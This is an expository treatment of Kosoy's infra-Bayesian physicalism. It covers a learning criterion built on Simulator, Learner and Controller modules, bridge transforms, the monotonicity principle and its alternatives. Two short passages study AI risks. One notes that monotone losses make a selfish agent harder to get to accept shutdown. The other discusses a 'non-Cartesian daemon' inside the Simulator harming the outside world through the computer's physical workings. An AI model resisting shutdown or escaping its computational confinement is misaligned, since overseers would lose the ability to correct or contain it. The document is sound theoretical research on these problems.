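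The agent knows the program but not its two million outputs, so it doesn't yet know which route is better under the prior. That is a mathematical question, which it can answer by running the program, without looking at the sky. This is why Kosoy says that learning mathematics amounts to approximating Bayesian planning under the physical prior.

The agent has no regret if it picks the northern route and a storm delays the ship, because 0.4 was the lowest expected loss available. Heaven and hell are swapped between environments E and F, so if the prior gives each environment a probability of 1/2, every first move has an expected loss of 1/2 and no regret. The agent that had to choose joints for a new alloy would also have no regret if it skipped the test because its prior made one theory very unlikely, even if that theory turned out to be true.

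An agent can therefore fully meet the standard and still do badly in the actual world if its prior is poor. Kosoy accepts this because of traps. She thinks computable mathematics is different because an agent with ample computing resources can learn it, if the side effects of running the computations don't count.

### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy divides the agent into three modules. The Simulator is a universal computer that runs thought experiments, such as rough simulations of possible plans. The Learner decides which computations the Simulator should start or stop, receives their results, and writes a program. The Controller is another universal computer, which runs this program and handles all the agent's actions and observations.

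The agent trains for τ steps and is then deployed. During training, the Learner exchanges commands and reports with the Simulator and sends the Controller one symbol of a program at each step. During deployment, the Controller runs the finished program and interacts with the outside world in real time. In the shipping example, the Learner simulates voyages during training and gives the Controller a program that sends the ship north or south. A much more complicated program could respond differently to every possible observation.

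Kosoy calls τ computational time. It could stand for any measure of the computing resources available for training, and the Controller's resources could grow with it too. The Learner receives no observations from outside during training, so it can't gather evidence about which physical universe it is in, however long it trains. The deployed program can still respond to such evidence. For example, it might wait for a weather report and then pick the route that is better under the prior updated on the report.

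A policy is now a rule that takes the record of training so far and returns a probability distribution over the Learner's next command and next symbol. The probabilities must be rational numbers, so that a program can compute them exactly. A metapolicy μ gives one policy, μ(τ), for each training time τ. The Learner's code defines a metapolicy because it takes the training time as an input. It may therefore behave differently with ten steps than with ten thousand.

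### Separate beliefs about mathematics and physics

Kosoy's criterion splits the joint belief of the original theory into two parts, because the agent learns about mathematics but not about physics. A hypothesis Θ is an ultracontribution only on Γ, the set of computational universes. The prior about physics is a function ξ that takes a computational universe y and returns an ultracontribution on the possible sets α. Each α contains the computational universes that the physical state leaves open. The joint belief is Θ ⋉ ξ.

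The two parts have to satisfy three coherence conditions.

1. ξ(y) puts mass only on sets α that contain y.
2. If ξ(y) contains a contribution, then ξ(y′) contains the part of it that lies on sets α with y′ in them. When the physical state leaves both y and y′ open, it can't depend on which of them is true.
3. Take any member of Θ and extend it to sets α in a way that ξ permits. Replace each y by s(y), for any function s from Γ to Γ, delete the mass where s(y) is not in α, and forget α. The result must belong to Θ.

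The third condition is the bridge transform's test in another form, and it limits how much an agent can claim to know about programs that might never run. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and under ξ the universe may leave it idle with probability up to 1/2. Suppose also that the agent wants to treat the output as a fair coin, with a mass of 1/2 on each value. Let s map both outputs to 0. The mass already on 0 stays there. Of the mass on 1, the half where the program is idle moves to 0, and the rest disappears. This puts a mass of 3/4 on output 0, which Θ must allow. By the same argument, Θ must also allow a mass of 3/4 on output 1.

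If the agent were certain that the universe ran the program, its belief in a fair coin could stay unchanged. If it were certain that the universe didn't, Θ would have to allow the full mass on either output, which is complete ignorance. So an agent can have a definite opinion about a program only to the extent that it expects the universe to run it. Kosoy notes that any initial belief about mathematics has a unique smallest extension that is coherent with a given ξ.

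She also sketches how to build a prior about physics that resembles Solomonoff's. Each hypothesis is a machine that can query two oracles about the outputs of programs. One oracle answers according to y and the other according to y′, and the machine decides whether the physical state leaves y′ open when y is true. It can exclude y′ only if the oracles gave different answers to at least one of its queries. In a universe with a calculator that shows the answer to 7 × 9, the machine would query that product. If y gives 63 and y′ gives 42, the screen would look different in the two cases, so the machine can exclude y′. When y′ is y itself, the answers never differ, so the machine can't exclude the truth. The machine also has random bits and bits that Murphy, the worst-case adversary, can set, so it can describe both chance and ignorance.

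### Supposing that the Learner follows a policy

To score a policy π at training time τ, the agent supposes that the Learner followed μ at all shorter training times and follows π at τ. Kosoy calls a computational universe y a consistent counterpossible for this supposition if it meets two conditions.

1. At every training time k below τ, the Learner's code in y returns exactly what μ(k) prescribes.
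2. At every training time up to and including τ, the three modules together respond to each external history just as they would if the supposed policies replaced the Learner's code.

Let C(π, τ) be the set of these counterpossibles. At τ, only the second condition applies, so the supposition is about what the whole agent does, not what the Learner inside it does.

Two policies that always lead to the same external behaviour therefore have the same C(π, τ), and so the same loss, even if one runs a thousand simulations and the other a million. The definition is designed to ignore this difference.

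It also protects the Learner from false reports. Suppose someone runs a copy of the Learner's code at training time τ and feeds it invented results. The supposition doesn't determine what the copy does, because the copy isn't connected to a real Simulator. If the supposition covered such copies too, the Learner could never rely on its own simulations. The fair counterfactual protects an agent's memory of its actions in a similar way.

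But the agent gets no such protection for its external memories, because the second condition applies to every external history, including fabricated ones. In the example with worlds A and B, a false memory of this kind made the naive counterfactual fail. Under the new criterion, both worlds belong to the prior about physics, so the agent no longer needs low regret in each. An agent that ignores the lamp because A is unlikely has the lowest possible expected loss, and therefore no regret.

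The second condition also requires the Controller to work correctly. Kosoy says learning doesn't strictly need this, but without it the actions and observations would lose their meaning.

### The inequality

The loss function l(τ, α) gives a number between 0 and 1 for each training time τ and physical state α. Let L(π, τ) be the largest expected value of l(τ, α) under any contribution in Θ ⋉ ξ, counting only mass on C(π, τ). This is the worst-case loss if the Learner follows π at time τ and μ before then.

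The criterion replaces the loss of the Learner's actual policy with a more forgiving quantity:

Lforg(μ, τ) = min over π of [L(π, τ) + d(π, μ(τ))].

Here d is the total variation distance between two policies, maximized over all possible Simulators. If we fix how the Simulator responds to every sequence of commands, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of training records. Two policies have a distance of 0 if they differ only on records that neither could produce.

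A metapolicy μ satisfies the learning condition for Θ if

Σ Lforg(μ, τ) ≤ Σ [min over π of L(π, τ) + X(τ) · ε(Θ, N)],

where both sums run over training times τ = 0, 1, …, N − 1. On the right, the minimum is the best loss achievable by changing the Learner's policy at τ alone. X(τ) is the largest probability that the joint belief gives to the existence of a copy of the agent at that training time. The regret bound ε(Θ, N) must go to zero as N grows, and it may do so more slowly for some hypotheses than for others.

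The comparison is the same as for Cartesian regret, except that the average is over training times instead of rounds of experience. The forgiving loss can't be below the best loss, because distances are never negative. It also can't exceed the best loss by more than the distance between μ(τ) and an optimal policy. An agent therefore meets the condition if its policy comes close to an optimal one as training gets longer.

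The event behind X(τ) consists of the sets α for which there is some policy π such that no element of α is in C(π, τ). For such an α, the physical state rules out at least one way the agent could behave, so something in the universe depends on the agent's behaviour. Kosoy describes these as the states in which at least one copy exists that has followed μ up to time τ, but her formula is slightly broader. If α contradicts what μ prescribes at some earlier training time, then C(π, τ) has no element in α for any π, so α counts even if no copy followed μ. This can only make X(τ) larger and the condition easier to meet.

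The factor X(τ) stops an agent from neglecting universes in which it is unlikely to exist. Suppose the agent exists with probability at most 0.001 and ε is 0.01. The condition then allows an excess loss of 0.00001. Without the factor, the condition would allow an excess loss of 0.01. An agent that failed completely whenever it existed would then pass, because these failures would add at most 0.001 to its expected loss.

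This factor restricts what the agent can care about. Here l depends only on α, whereas in the original theory the loss may also depend on the outputs of computations, as Kosoy said when explaining the monotonicity principle without symbols. If l could depend on outputs directly, an agent might have a loss of 1 because its code would press left on some history, even though nothing ever ran the code. Its policy would then matter in universes where X(τ) is zero, and the condition would allow no error there. Kosoy says that such a loss would require dropping the factor or changing other parts of the definition.

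### Why the Learner needs randomness

The shipping problem shows how an agent might satisfy the inequality. The Learner picks 1,000 weather patterns at random for each route, simulates the voyages, and tells the Controller to take the route with fewer late ships. About 400 ships should be late on the northern route and 500 on the southern one, so the Learner chooses wrongly only if chance eliminates this gap of 100.

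Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded numbers is far from its expected value. With n simulations of each route, the chance that the gap falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−t²/n). For t = 100 and n = 1,000, this bound is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A wrong choice adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the Learner's regret is less than 0.000005.

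Suppose each simulation takes one step, and the Learner divides its steps evenly between the routes. After τ steps, the chance of a wrong choice is at most about e^(−0.005τ). Multiplying this by 0.1 and summing over all training times gives a total regret of about 20, most of it from short training times. If the agent certainly exists, ε(Θ, N) can therefore be about 20/N, which is 0.002 for N = 10,000. The same Learner does equally well under the opposite hypothesis, in which the southern route is late for 400,000 patterns and the northern one for 500,000.

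A Learner that always tested the same patterns could fail badly. If the hypothesis gives only the two totals and doesn't specify which patterns cause delays, Murphy can arrange the delays in any way that fits the totals. If the Learner tests the patterns in numerical order, Murphy can make the northern ship late under patterns 1 to 400,000 and the southern ship late under patterns 500,001 to 1,000,000. After 1,000 simulations of each route, the Learner has seen the northern ship arrive late every time and the southern ship never, so it picks the southern route with complete confidence.

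More testing hardly helps. After 800,000 simulations of each route, the Learner has counted 400,000 late ships in the north and 300,000 in the south, so it still chooses wrongly. It chooses correctly only once it has tested more than 900,000 of the million patterns. When the Learner draws patterns at random, Murphy has to fix the outputs without knowing which patterns will be tested, so a thousand simulations of each route are enough.

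### Ten thousand copies

Randomness causes a new problem if the universe runs many copies of the agent. Suppose 10,000 copies each control one switch, and a machine runs a certain program only if all the switches are set correctly. The loss is 0 if the program runs and 1 if it doesn't. Each Learner independently writes a good program for its Controller with probability 0.999 and a faulty one otherwise.

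The chance that all 10,000 copies succeed is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 0.00005. Any one copy could safely ignore its 0.001 chance of failure, but at least one copy is almost certain to fail, so the ordinary expected loss is about 0.99995. To avoid this, training would have to make the error rate much smaller than 1 in 10,000, but the prior about physics might include universes with any number of copies.

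Kosoy added the distance term for this reason. A policy that never writes the faulty program has a loss of 0 and is at a distance of 0.001 from the Learner's policy, so the forgiving loss is at most 0.001.

This helps less when the hypothesis is imprecise, because the formula requires one nearby policy that does well in the worst case. Suppose the 10,000 copies all face the shipping problem and the loss is high if even one picks the southern route. With 1,000 simulations of each route, Hoeffding's bound implies that the chance of at least one copy picking it could be as high as 36 per cent. If the hypothesis specifies the result for every weather pattern, a nearby policy can avoid drawing the misleading samples. But if it gives only the totals, any sample could mislead under some arrangement of results across weather patterns, and no single nearby policy avoids misleading samples under every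 arrangement. Longer training still helps, because with 2,000 simulations of each route the bound on each copy's chance of error falls to e⁻²⁰, and the chance that any of the 10,000 errs is at most about 1 in 50,000.

The forgiving loss can also be small for a policy that really does badly. For example, a predictor might know the probabilities with which the agent acts, and withhold a reward if the agent has any chance of taking both boxes. An agent that takes both with probability 0.001 misses the reward and has a loss of 1, but its forgiving loss is only 0.001, because a nearby policy never takes both.

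This gap closes if the predictor responds smoothly. If it gives the reward with a probability equal to the agent's chance of taking one box, the agent loses it only one time in a thousand. Technically, the predictor's behaviour must be Lipschitz in the agent's policy, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities causes at most a proportionally small change in the response. Kosoy suspects, but hasn't proved, that under this condition the advice converges over many repetitions to that of functional decision theory. In that theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs.

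### Side effects, early mistakes and endless programs

The definition makes learning easier by leaving some consequences out of the score, most importantly the side effects of running simulations. A computation might disturb the world around the computer, or it might matter in itself. For example, running a simulation that contained suffering people would be what some writers call "mindcrime".

Kosoy ignores side effects because learning needs unlimited experiments. Suppose each simulated voyage added 0.0001 to the loss. Two thousand simulations would add 0.2, for a total of about 0.6, while tossing a coin to choose the route has an expected loss of 0.45. The agent could run fewer simulations, but at some point another one would always add more loss than it was expected to prevent, so the agent's chance of choosing the wrong route would never go to zero, however long the training time.

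Another danger is a "non-Cartesian daemon", a program inside the Simulator that harms the outside world through the physical workings of the computer instead of through its output. Kosoy thinks this is unlikely during training, because nothing in the Simulator can access external observations then, which leaves little chance to learn how to mount a cyberattack. During deployment, the danger would come from the algorithm that the Controller runs, and the criterion takes that algorithm's effects into account. She adds that the agent might be able to modify itself to become safer, and that its designers could give it actions for doing so, although this would probably need a carefully shaped prior.

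Her argument about training isn't conclusive. The Simulator runs models of the physical universe based on the agent's prior, so a program inside it might learn a good deal about the world without any observations. The argument also doesn't address mindcrime. Simulated people could suffer even if the simulation can't escape, and an agent could fully satisfy the learning condition while causing a great deal of suffering.

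The criterion also ignores the effect of a choice at one training time on the losses at later ones. Suppose a predictor runs the version of the agent that has trained for one step. If that version presses right, the loss is 1 at every later training time, whatever the later versions do. The criterion takes the earlier press as given, so the agent has no regret at those later times, even though a different metapolicy would have avoided the loss.

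This is a trap in computational time. A version that has trained for one step has had no chance to discover the predictor, so a criterion that required the right press would run into the same difficulty as in the heaven and hell example. Kosoy therefore scores each training time separately. The drawback is that a metapolicy can count as having learnt even if one early mistake ruined everything that followed.

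Kosoy expects ε(Θ, N) to depend on the length of the hypothesis's description and on how much computation is needed, according to the hypothesis itself, to run the programs that would test it. If a hypothesis implies that a program outputs 1 within a million steps, the Learner can check this by waiting. Even if the Learner's regret is 1 at every training time up to a million and 0 afterwards, its average regret falls to 0.01 by N = 100 million. Programs that never halt need different treatment, because the Learner may run one for a million steps without discovering whether it would stop at the next.

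A hypothesis about a program that never halts can't give a true time limit of this kind, and if it gives no limit, testing it takes infinite resources. The criterion doesn't require the agent to learn such hypotheses, which seems reasonable because no amount of simulation could settle them.

### The charge of abandoning updateless choice

The original agent chooses using a prior that never changes. Kosoy calls this "priorism", though it is more commonly known as updatelessness. She acknowledges that the new criterion departs from it in two ways. A strictly updateless agent would count the side effects of its simulations, and it would evaluate its actual probabilities of acting rather than those of a better policy nearby.

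Kosoy defends both departures with an idea of fairness from Yudkowsky's original paper on timeless decision theory. Critics of such theories point out that a predictor could reward irrational agents. Yudkowsky replied that a decision problem is fair only if its outcome depends on what the agent decides, and not on how it reaches the decision. On this view, side effects belong to the agent's internal process of thought, so they shouldn't count against the agent. A tiny probability of error is also, in some sense, part of how the agent decides.

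The defence works well for a predictor that punishes an agent just for thinking. It is less convincing for a simulation that causes real suffering, because the suffering is an ordinary consequence of what the agent did, and nobody designed the problem to penalise rational agents. Kosoy's practical argument, that learning requires unlimited experiments, is a better reason to ignore the suffering in the definition, but it doesn't make the suffering less important.

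Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, has pointed out that updatelessness also conflicts with learning itself. An agent that learns a mathematical fact should act on it, while an updateless agent should keep to the policy that looked best before it learned the fact. Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin shows the difference. The parity of some distant digit of π replaces the coin toss, with even counting as heads and odd as tails.

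Suppose the losses are the same as in the version with a debt. For an agent that considers both parities equally likely, the expected loss is 0.1 for paying and 0.5 for refusing.

Now suppose the predictor repeats the game at every training time with the same digit. If the digit is even, an agent that always pays loses 0.2 every time. Refusing would have a loss of 0 under the hypothesis that the digit is even, so the agent's average regret stays at 0.2 however large N becomes, and it fails the learning condition. An agent that meets the condition must nearly always refuse once it has had time to compute the digit.

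If the predictor uses a new digit at each training time, a hypothesis might treat the digits as independent fair coins. Paying then has an expected loss of 0.1 each time and refusing has 0.5, so an agent that refuses has an average regret of 0.4. Kosoy expects agents that meet her criterion to pay in this case, as an updateless agent would. She thinks changing the digit every k rounds would also be enough. But she leaves open what makes a coin "new" and, more generally, when the criterion leads to updateless choices.

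She suggests that this resolves Demski's tension. The agent acts on a fact that recurs, but follows its advance policy across a series of new facts. The resolution doesn't extend to a mugging that happens at only one training time. A single mistake adds at most 1/N to the average regret, which vanishes as N grows, so the criterion permits the agent either to pay or to refuse.

### What remains to be proved

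Kosoy has defined a standard for learning but hasn't proved that any interesting class of hypotheses is learnable by it. In April 2025, Ogren wrote in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that no one had yet defined a notion of regret for physicalist agents that allows learnability. Kosoy's inequality is a candidate. The shipping example suggests that the inequality isn't hopeless, but the example involves only two hypotheses, one copy of the agent and a program that always halts quickly.

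The definition also has gaps. It assumes that the Simulator can run any computation, and that any particular halting computation runs fast once the training time is long enough, but Kosoy doesn't state these assumptions mathematically. She also assumes that every joint belief splits into a belief about mathematics and a response of physics to it, and asks whether the theory should relax this assumption.

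A Simulator that can run any program also needs an infinite list of programs, but the 2021 article defines the bridge transform only for a finite Γ. Kosoy worked on an extension at a Topos Institute workshop in January 2023. Her first idea was to allow any suitable infinite space and use only its topology, which determines which computational universes count as close together, but this ran into problems. She now restricts the replacement functions s instead. Each new output may depend on only finitely many old ones, and each old output may affect only finitely many new ones. She calls the resulting structure a profinite field space. For finitely many programs, every function from Γ to Γ is still allowed.

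The proof methods that work for Cartesian agents don't apply directly here. Kosoy has noted that an agent can learn any finite set of hypotheses if time divides into episodes and nothing carries over from one to the next. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, is enough if each hypothesis is treated as an arm. But Exp3 requires the loss from each episode as input, while Kosoy's Learner never observes the losses from deployment and has to work them out by simulation.

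Ordinary learning theory does have theorems about simulation. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) showed that learners with access to a simulator can achieve the same kind of error bounds that hold for independent data. These bounds depend on the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of prediction rules is. They also gave a single algorithm that learns any class of finite VC dimension whenever some program can generate the data within a fixed polynomial time limit. The algorithm's regret depends on the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process generating the data, roughly the length of the shortest program that can generate the data within that limit.

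This resembles the bound Kosoy hopes for, since ε(Θ, N) should also combine description length with computing time. But the learner Voitovych and colleagues studied has an easier task, because it only predicts data. A physicalist agent has to plan for a universe that may contain other copies of its own code, and its hypotheses about mathematics include hypotheses about what that code will do.

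## Dropping the requirement that more computation is never worse

The loss in Kosoy's learning criterion can depend in any way on which computations the universe runs. The 2021 theory is stricter, because its loss functions have to obey the monotonicity principle. If β and α are two sets of computational universes that both contain y, and β lies inside α, then

L(y, β) ≤ L(y, α).

A smaller set leaves fewer outputs open, so the universe runs more computations. The principle therefore means that more computation is never worse.

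### Where the principle comes from

The principle follows from the bridge transform; Kosoy and Appel didn't choose it for its moral appeal. The transform tests a candidate by replacing y with s(y) and deleting the mass wherever s(y) is not in α. If a candidate passes and we shrink one of its sets from α to a smaller set β that still contains y, the test deletes at least as much mass as before, because anything outside α is also outside β. The remaining contribution is therefore smaller or unchanged. An ultracontribution contains every contribution smaller than its members, so the altered candidate also passes.

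So whenever Br(Θ) permits some set of computations to run, it also permits more of them to run. An adversary looking for the worst case can use this freedom. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function L has the same worst-case expected value as

Lmax(y, α) = the largest L(y, β) over all β inside α that contain y.

Lmax always obeys the principle. An agent could start with a loss function that breaks it, but the bridge transform would hide the difference.

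Kosoy illustrates the consequences with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent's decision in the red room, in the green room, in both or in neither. (This leaves out cases where the physical state links the two decisions without fixing either.) The principle imposes four inequalities:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red only)
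- L(neither) ≥ L(green only)
- L(red only) ≥ L(both)
- L(green only) ≥ L(both)

The agent may prefer either room to the other, but "neither" has to be the worst case and "both" the best. Suppose the red room is a torture chamber, and the agent would rather not exist than be there.

| The universe runs | L | Lmax |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

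Under Lmax, torture is no worse than not existing, and a life in the green room is no better with the torture left out.

### What a Cartesian loss function gives up

A Cartesian loss function has no such restrictions. One observation could represent death, and the loss for a destiny ending in that observation could be anything. The physicalised loss keeps the ranking of complete destinies. But if death means that the universe stops running the agent's code, then for a selfish agent death has to be the worst outcome, and an extra copy of the agent can never make the outcome worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to accept shutdown.

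If an agent cares about more than itself, the requirement makes the destruction of everything that matters to it, rather than its own death, the worst possible outcome. The agent can then never count it as bad to create another world with no causal connection to this one, however miserable that world's inhabitants are.

Most people can imagine a world worse than nothing, so the principle doesn't seem to describe them accurately. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that people are not perfect physicalists. They also suggested that a preference for death over torture might reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife, which would make death better than the worst outcome. Their last option was to accept the principle and its odd consequences.

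They argued that an AI with a monotone version of its user's loss function might still do little harm. It would choose wrongly between destruction and something worse, but a great deal would already have gone wrong before it faced that choice. In a less reassuring example of theirs, an AI that serves several people might create a separate world for each, and one person's ideal world might contain what another considers atrocities.

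### Torture inside the quarks

A 2023 post, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity*, traces the problem to infra-Bayesianism itself. Its one added moral assumption is that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. The 2021 theory makes a strong version of this assumption, because under it, running a program twice on the same history counts for no more than running it once.

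In the post's example, an agent agrees to create a person and torture him for a hundred years in return for a child getting an ice cream. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes that an enormous number of copies of this torture already exist there. If badness grows as the square root of the number of copies and there are already a trillion, one more adds only 0.0000005 times the badness of the first. The agent doesn't assume that there are hidden ice creams, because they would make the world better.

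Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesianism doesn't require that, and an agent whose hypothesis excluded hidden simulations would refuse. The 2021 theory allows hidden simulations because of how hypotheses behave when the agent refines its description of the physical world. Kosoy conjectures that this behaviour matters for learning, but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

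Another commenter objected to worst-case reasoning more generally. Random damage to a city or a human body nearly always makes things worse, which is a reason for pessimism, but random damage to a minefield makes it safer. The commenter suggested giving a completely randomised world a utility of zero and having the adversary push outcomes towards zero instead of towards the worst. The agent would have no reason to fill the quarks with torture. But it would also lose the basic guarantee of the worst-case rule, since outcomes could be far worse than the value it planned for.

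The post concedes that the problem disappears if the badness of torture is proportional to the number of copies. Making this assumption would mean rebuilding the physicalist theory.

### Running only what has to run

Kosoy later worked out how to drop monotonicity while keeping the rule about copies, and Ogren presented this mathematics in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. In the new version, a computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Ψ on pairs (y, α) that meets two conditions.

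1. Ψ puts mass only on pairs in which y is in α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace y by s(y) in every pair and delete the mass where s(y) is not in α. The result must belong to Ψ.

The second condition stops the agent from being sure of an output that the universe never computes. Suppose Γ = {1, 2, 3}. If Ψ allows the full mass on (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also allow the full mass on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and on (3, {1, 2, 3}). But it can allow the full mass on (1, {1}) while allowing nothing else except smaller contributions, because any s that changes 1 deletes the mass.

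The condition also constrains programs that depend on one another. Suppose the universe runs a program Q exactly when another program P outputs 0, and P has two possible outputs. If α left P's output open, we could change that output and keep the same α. But α determines whether Q runs, so Q would sometimes run when it shouldn't. The universe therefore has to run P as well. Ogren adds that if P has more than two possible outputs, the universe may run it only partly, determining whether the output is 0 but not which other output occurs.

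Neither condition lets the adversary shrink α at will. A hypothesis can therefore make it certain that a program is idle, and the loss can be any function of y and α.

The agent still needs a way to get from a belief Θ about programs and physics to a hypothesis of this kind. The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), does this in four steps:

1. Find the original transform, Br(Θ).
2. Keep only its maximal members, which are those that would leave Br(Θ) if we added mass to them or enlarged any α.
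3. Apply every function s to these members, with the same deletions as in the second condition.
4. Take the closed convex hull of the results and add every contribution that has less mass.

The last step removes mass but never shrinks α, so it doesn't restore monotonicity. Kosoy says informally that a program doesn't run unless Θ contains a reason why it must.

For the broken screen that always shows 0, the original transform leaves open whether the program runs. The maximal members all have α = {0, 1}, so under the conservative transform the program certainly doesn't run. For the noisy screen that is right with probability 0.8, the original transform gives a probability of at least 0.6 that the program runs, and the conservative transform gives exactly 0.6.

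Ogren's post proves that CBr(Θ), once we forget the physical states, always meets the two conditions. If a hypothesis already meets them and we treat the sets α as physical states, the transform returns it unchanged. Every computationalist hypothesis can therefore come from some belief about physics. Mixtures and intersections of such hypotheses also meet the conditions.

Without this requirement, a selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge the world by the best-off copy. A loss function can also penalise a computation simply for running, for example if it simulates a person in pain. The agent can still learn something about the result through rough reasoning, without running the whole computation. Ogren warns that an agent that avoids such computations too strongly may be unable to learn, and suggests that it might have to ignore this risk on one trusted computer.

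### The property that the new transform loses

The original bridge transform has a property called refinement. If one belief lies inside another, and is therefore more informative, its bridge transform also lies inside the other's. Learning more can then rule out possibilities but never add any.

Ogren gives a counterexample for the conservative transform. Let Γ = {1, 2}, and let there be only one physical state. The belief ⊤ contains every contribution, while the belief Ξ contains only those that put all their mass on output 1.

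| Belief | Pairs allowed by the original transform | Pairs allowed by the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | (1, {1}), (2, {2}), (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) | (1, {1, 2}), (2, {1, 2}) |
| Ξ | (1, {1}) | (1, {1}) |

Although Ξ lies inside ⊤, the conservative transform of Ξ contains a pair that the transform of ⊤ excludes. ⊤ was supposed to express complete ignorance, but under the conservative transform it implies that nothing physical depends on the program.

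Kosoy and Appel considered using maximal members in 2021 and rejected the idea for this reason. They also pointed out that it causes problems for a second kind of refinement, in which the agent describes the same world in more detail. Suppose the machine with the broken screen also contains a chip that stores the program's output. The program counts as idle if the description covers only the screen, but as running if the description includes the chip. With the original transform, the description without the chip would have left both possibilities open.

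They expected the loss of refinement to damage learning in some way. If the more informative belief is true, a policy's worst-case loss under the vaguer one should still be a valid upper limit. Refinement ensures this, because the maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the whole set. Without refinement, an agent can rely on a vague but accurate belief and still do worse than that belief seemed to guarantee.

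Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy. The choice between these two would probably depend on whether refinement belongs on that list.

### The Cartesian loss under the new transform

No published proof covers translated causal laws under the conservative transform, but the answer follows from Proposition 4.1. It describes Br(ΘΛ) as a core together with everything we can get from that core by removing mass or shrinking α. In the core, α is always P(d), the set of policies compatible with the destiny d.

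A maximal member can't be a reduced version of anything else, so it belongs to the core. Applying a function s to it may change y and delete mass, but it leaves d alone, and so α is still P(d). The bridge transform's own test ensures that the result still fits the law. The core is also closed and convex and contains every contribution with less mass than its members, so none of the four steps leads outside it. In the other direction, a member of the core with as much mass as the law allows is always maximal, because no α in Br(ΘΛ) can be larger than P(d). The conservative transform is therefore the whole core and nothing else:

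CBr(ΘΛ) = ⊤Γ ⋉ (Λ with α = P(d)).

This is the original formula without the arrow. The universe runs the agent's replies in the destiny that occurs, and no others.

The rest of the proof that Lpol(π, ΘΛ) = V(π, Λ) works as before and still requires non-negative losses and at least two actions, but it is shorter because there are no extra copies to handle. The equality now holds for every loss function on pairs (y, α) that agrees with the Cartesian loss when the universe runs exactly one complete destiny, and regret carries over in the same way. On the button machine, the policy of pressing right and then responding sensibly to the lamp has a Cartesian loss of 0.36. Under the original transform, judging the world by the worst-off copy raised this to 0.6. Under the conservative transform, judging it by either the best-off or the worst-off copy gives 0.36.

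For an agent with a computer, the equality still holds, at least for the physicalised loss. The conservative transform lies inside the original one, so it can't raise any policy's loss. It can't lower the loss either, because under the policy being evaluated, every case that Proposition 4.4 guarantees lies below some maximal member, and enlarging α up to the proposition's other bound never changes which of the agent's own replies are realised. Other loss functions would need a further argument, because the proposition gives only bounds on the original transform.

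Dropping monotonicity also helps with the predictor that simulates the agent to the end of the game. In the version with a debt, the best-off-copy rule made the agent refuse to pay. If the worst-off copy counts instead, refusing has a loss of 0 on heads and 1 on tails, for an expected loss of 0.5. Paying has a loss of 0.2 on heads, and also on tails because the simulated copy pays, so its expected loss is 0.2. The agent therefore pays, as a Cartesian agent would, although the Cartesian agent's expected loss from paying is 0.1.

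Without the monotonicity principle, a loss function could even match the Cartesian figures exactly by counting only the tails copy whenever the universe runs both. But such a function has to specify in advance which copy is simulated, so it works for this puzzle and not in general. These figures also assume that the conservative transform yields exactly the copies described, because nobody has worked out the transform for pseudocausal laws.

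### Giving one agent a privileged place

Kosoy's other approach starts from the possibility that people are Cartesian agents, since they find monotonicity absurd and took centuries to accept that the Earth has no special position in the universe. That would be a problem for physicalist superimitation, her proposal for an AI that works out what its user values and acts on it, because the proposal treats the user as a physicalist. She therefore describes a "transcartesian" agent, which gives a special place to a reference agent, such as its user, but not to itself.

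A transcartesian hypothesis has the usual physical states and joint belief about programs and physics, plus a map b from each physical state x to a history b(x) of actions and observations for the reference agent, here the user. The belief may put mass on a pair (y, x), where y specifies the programs' outputs, only if every action in b(x) is the one that the user's source code returns in y.

The loss can then be any function of b(x), with no monotonicity requirement. If the user is Alice, the loss can be 1 for a history in which she sees the red room, 0 for one in which she sees the green room, and 0.5 for one that ends before she sees either, so an early end doesn't have to be the worst case. A second copy of Alice elsewhere doesn't affect the loss, because b picks out one history. Kosoy also allows a hybrid in which the loss depends on the realised computations as well, but that part still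 has to be monotone.

The map is a bridge rule, so it must count towards the length of the hypothesis, and the problems with long bridge rules return. For example, the transcartesian agent might come to believe that Alice lives in a simulation run from another universe. Kosoy argues that this is not a failure of alignment, because Alice would find the same hypothesis compelling. This argument depends on Alice reasoning like a Cartesian agent with a similar prior. If she does, she and the agent will agree, but the simulators could mislead them both.

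The conservative transform avoids this drawback because its hypotheses don't privilege anyone, but the transcartesian approach can keep the original bridge transform and its refinement property.

### What no experiment can show

An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program is not running. Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle expressed this fact about learning, and that neither change removes it. The new definition lets a hypothesis include the claim that a program is not running, but it doesn't provide evidence for that claim.

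Suppose a program simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if the universe runs it. There are two hypotheses about a sealed machine whose screen always shows 0. Under the first, nothing in the machine depends on the program. Under the second, a hidden chip will store the program's output. The agent can prevent this by destroying the machine, which adds 0.3 to the agent's loss.

| Choice | Loss if there is no chip | Loss if there is a chip | Largest regret |
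|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine alone | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Destroy it | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the agent can toss a coin whose outcome the adversary can't predict, its best compromise is to destroy the machine with probability 0.7, which gives a regret of 0.21 under each hypothesis. If nothing the agent can do reveals the chip, a longer life doesn't help, and the two hypotheses are not learnable as a class. If the chip also lit a lamp, the agent could detect the chip by looking at the lamp.

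This failure can occur without a trap in the usual sense. Even if the agent faced the same choice every day and could always change its mind, it would have no evidence that gave it a reason to.

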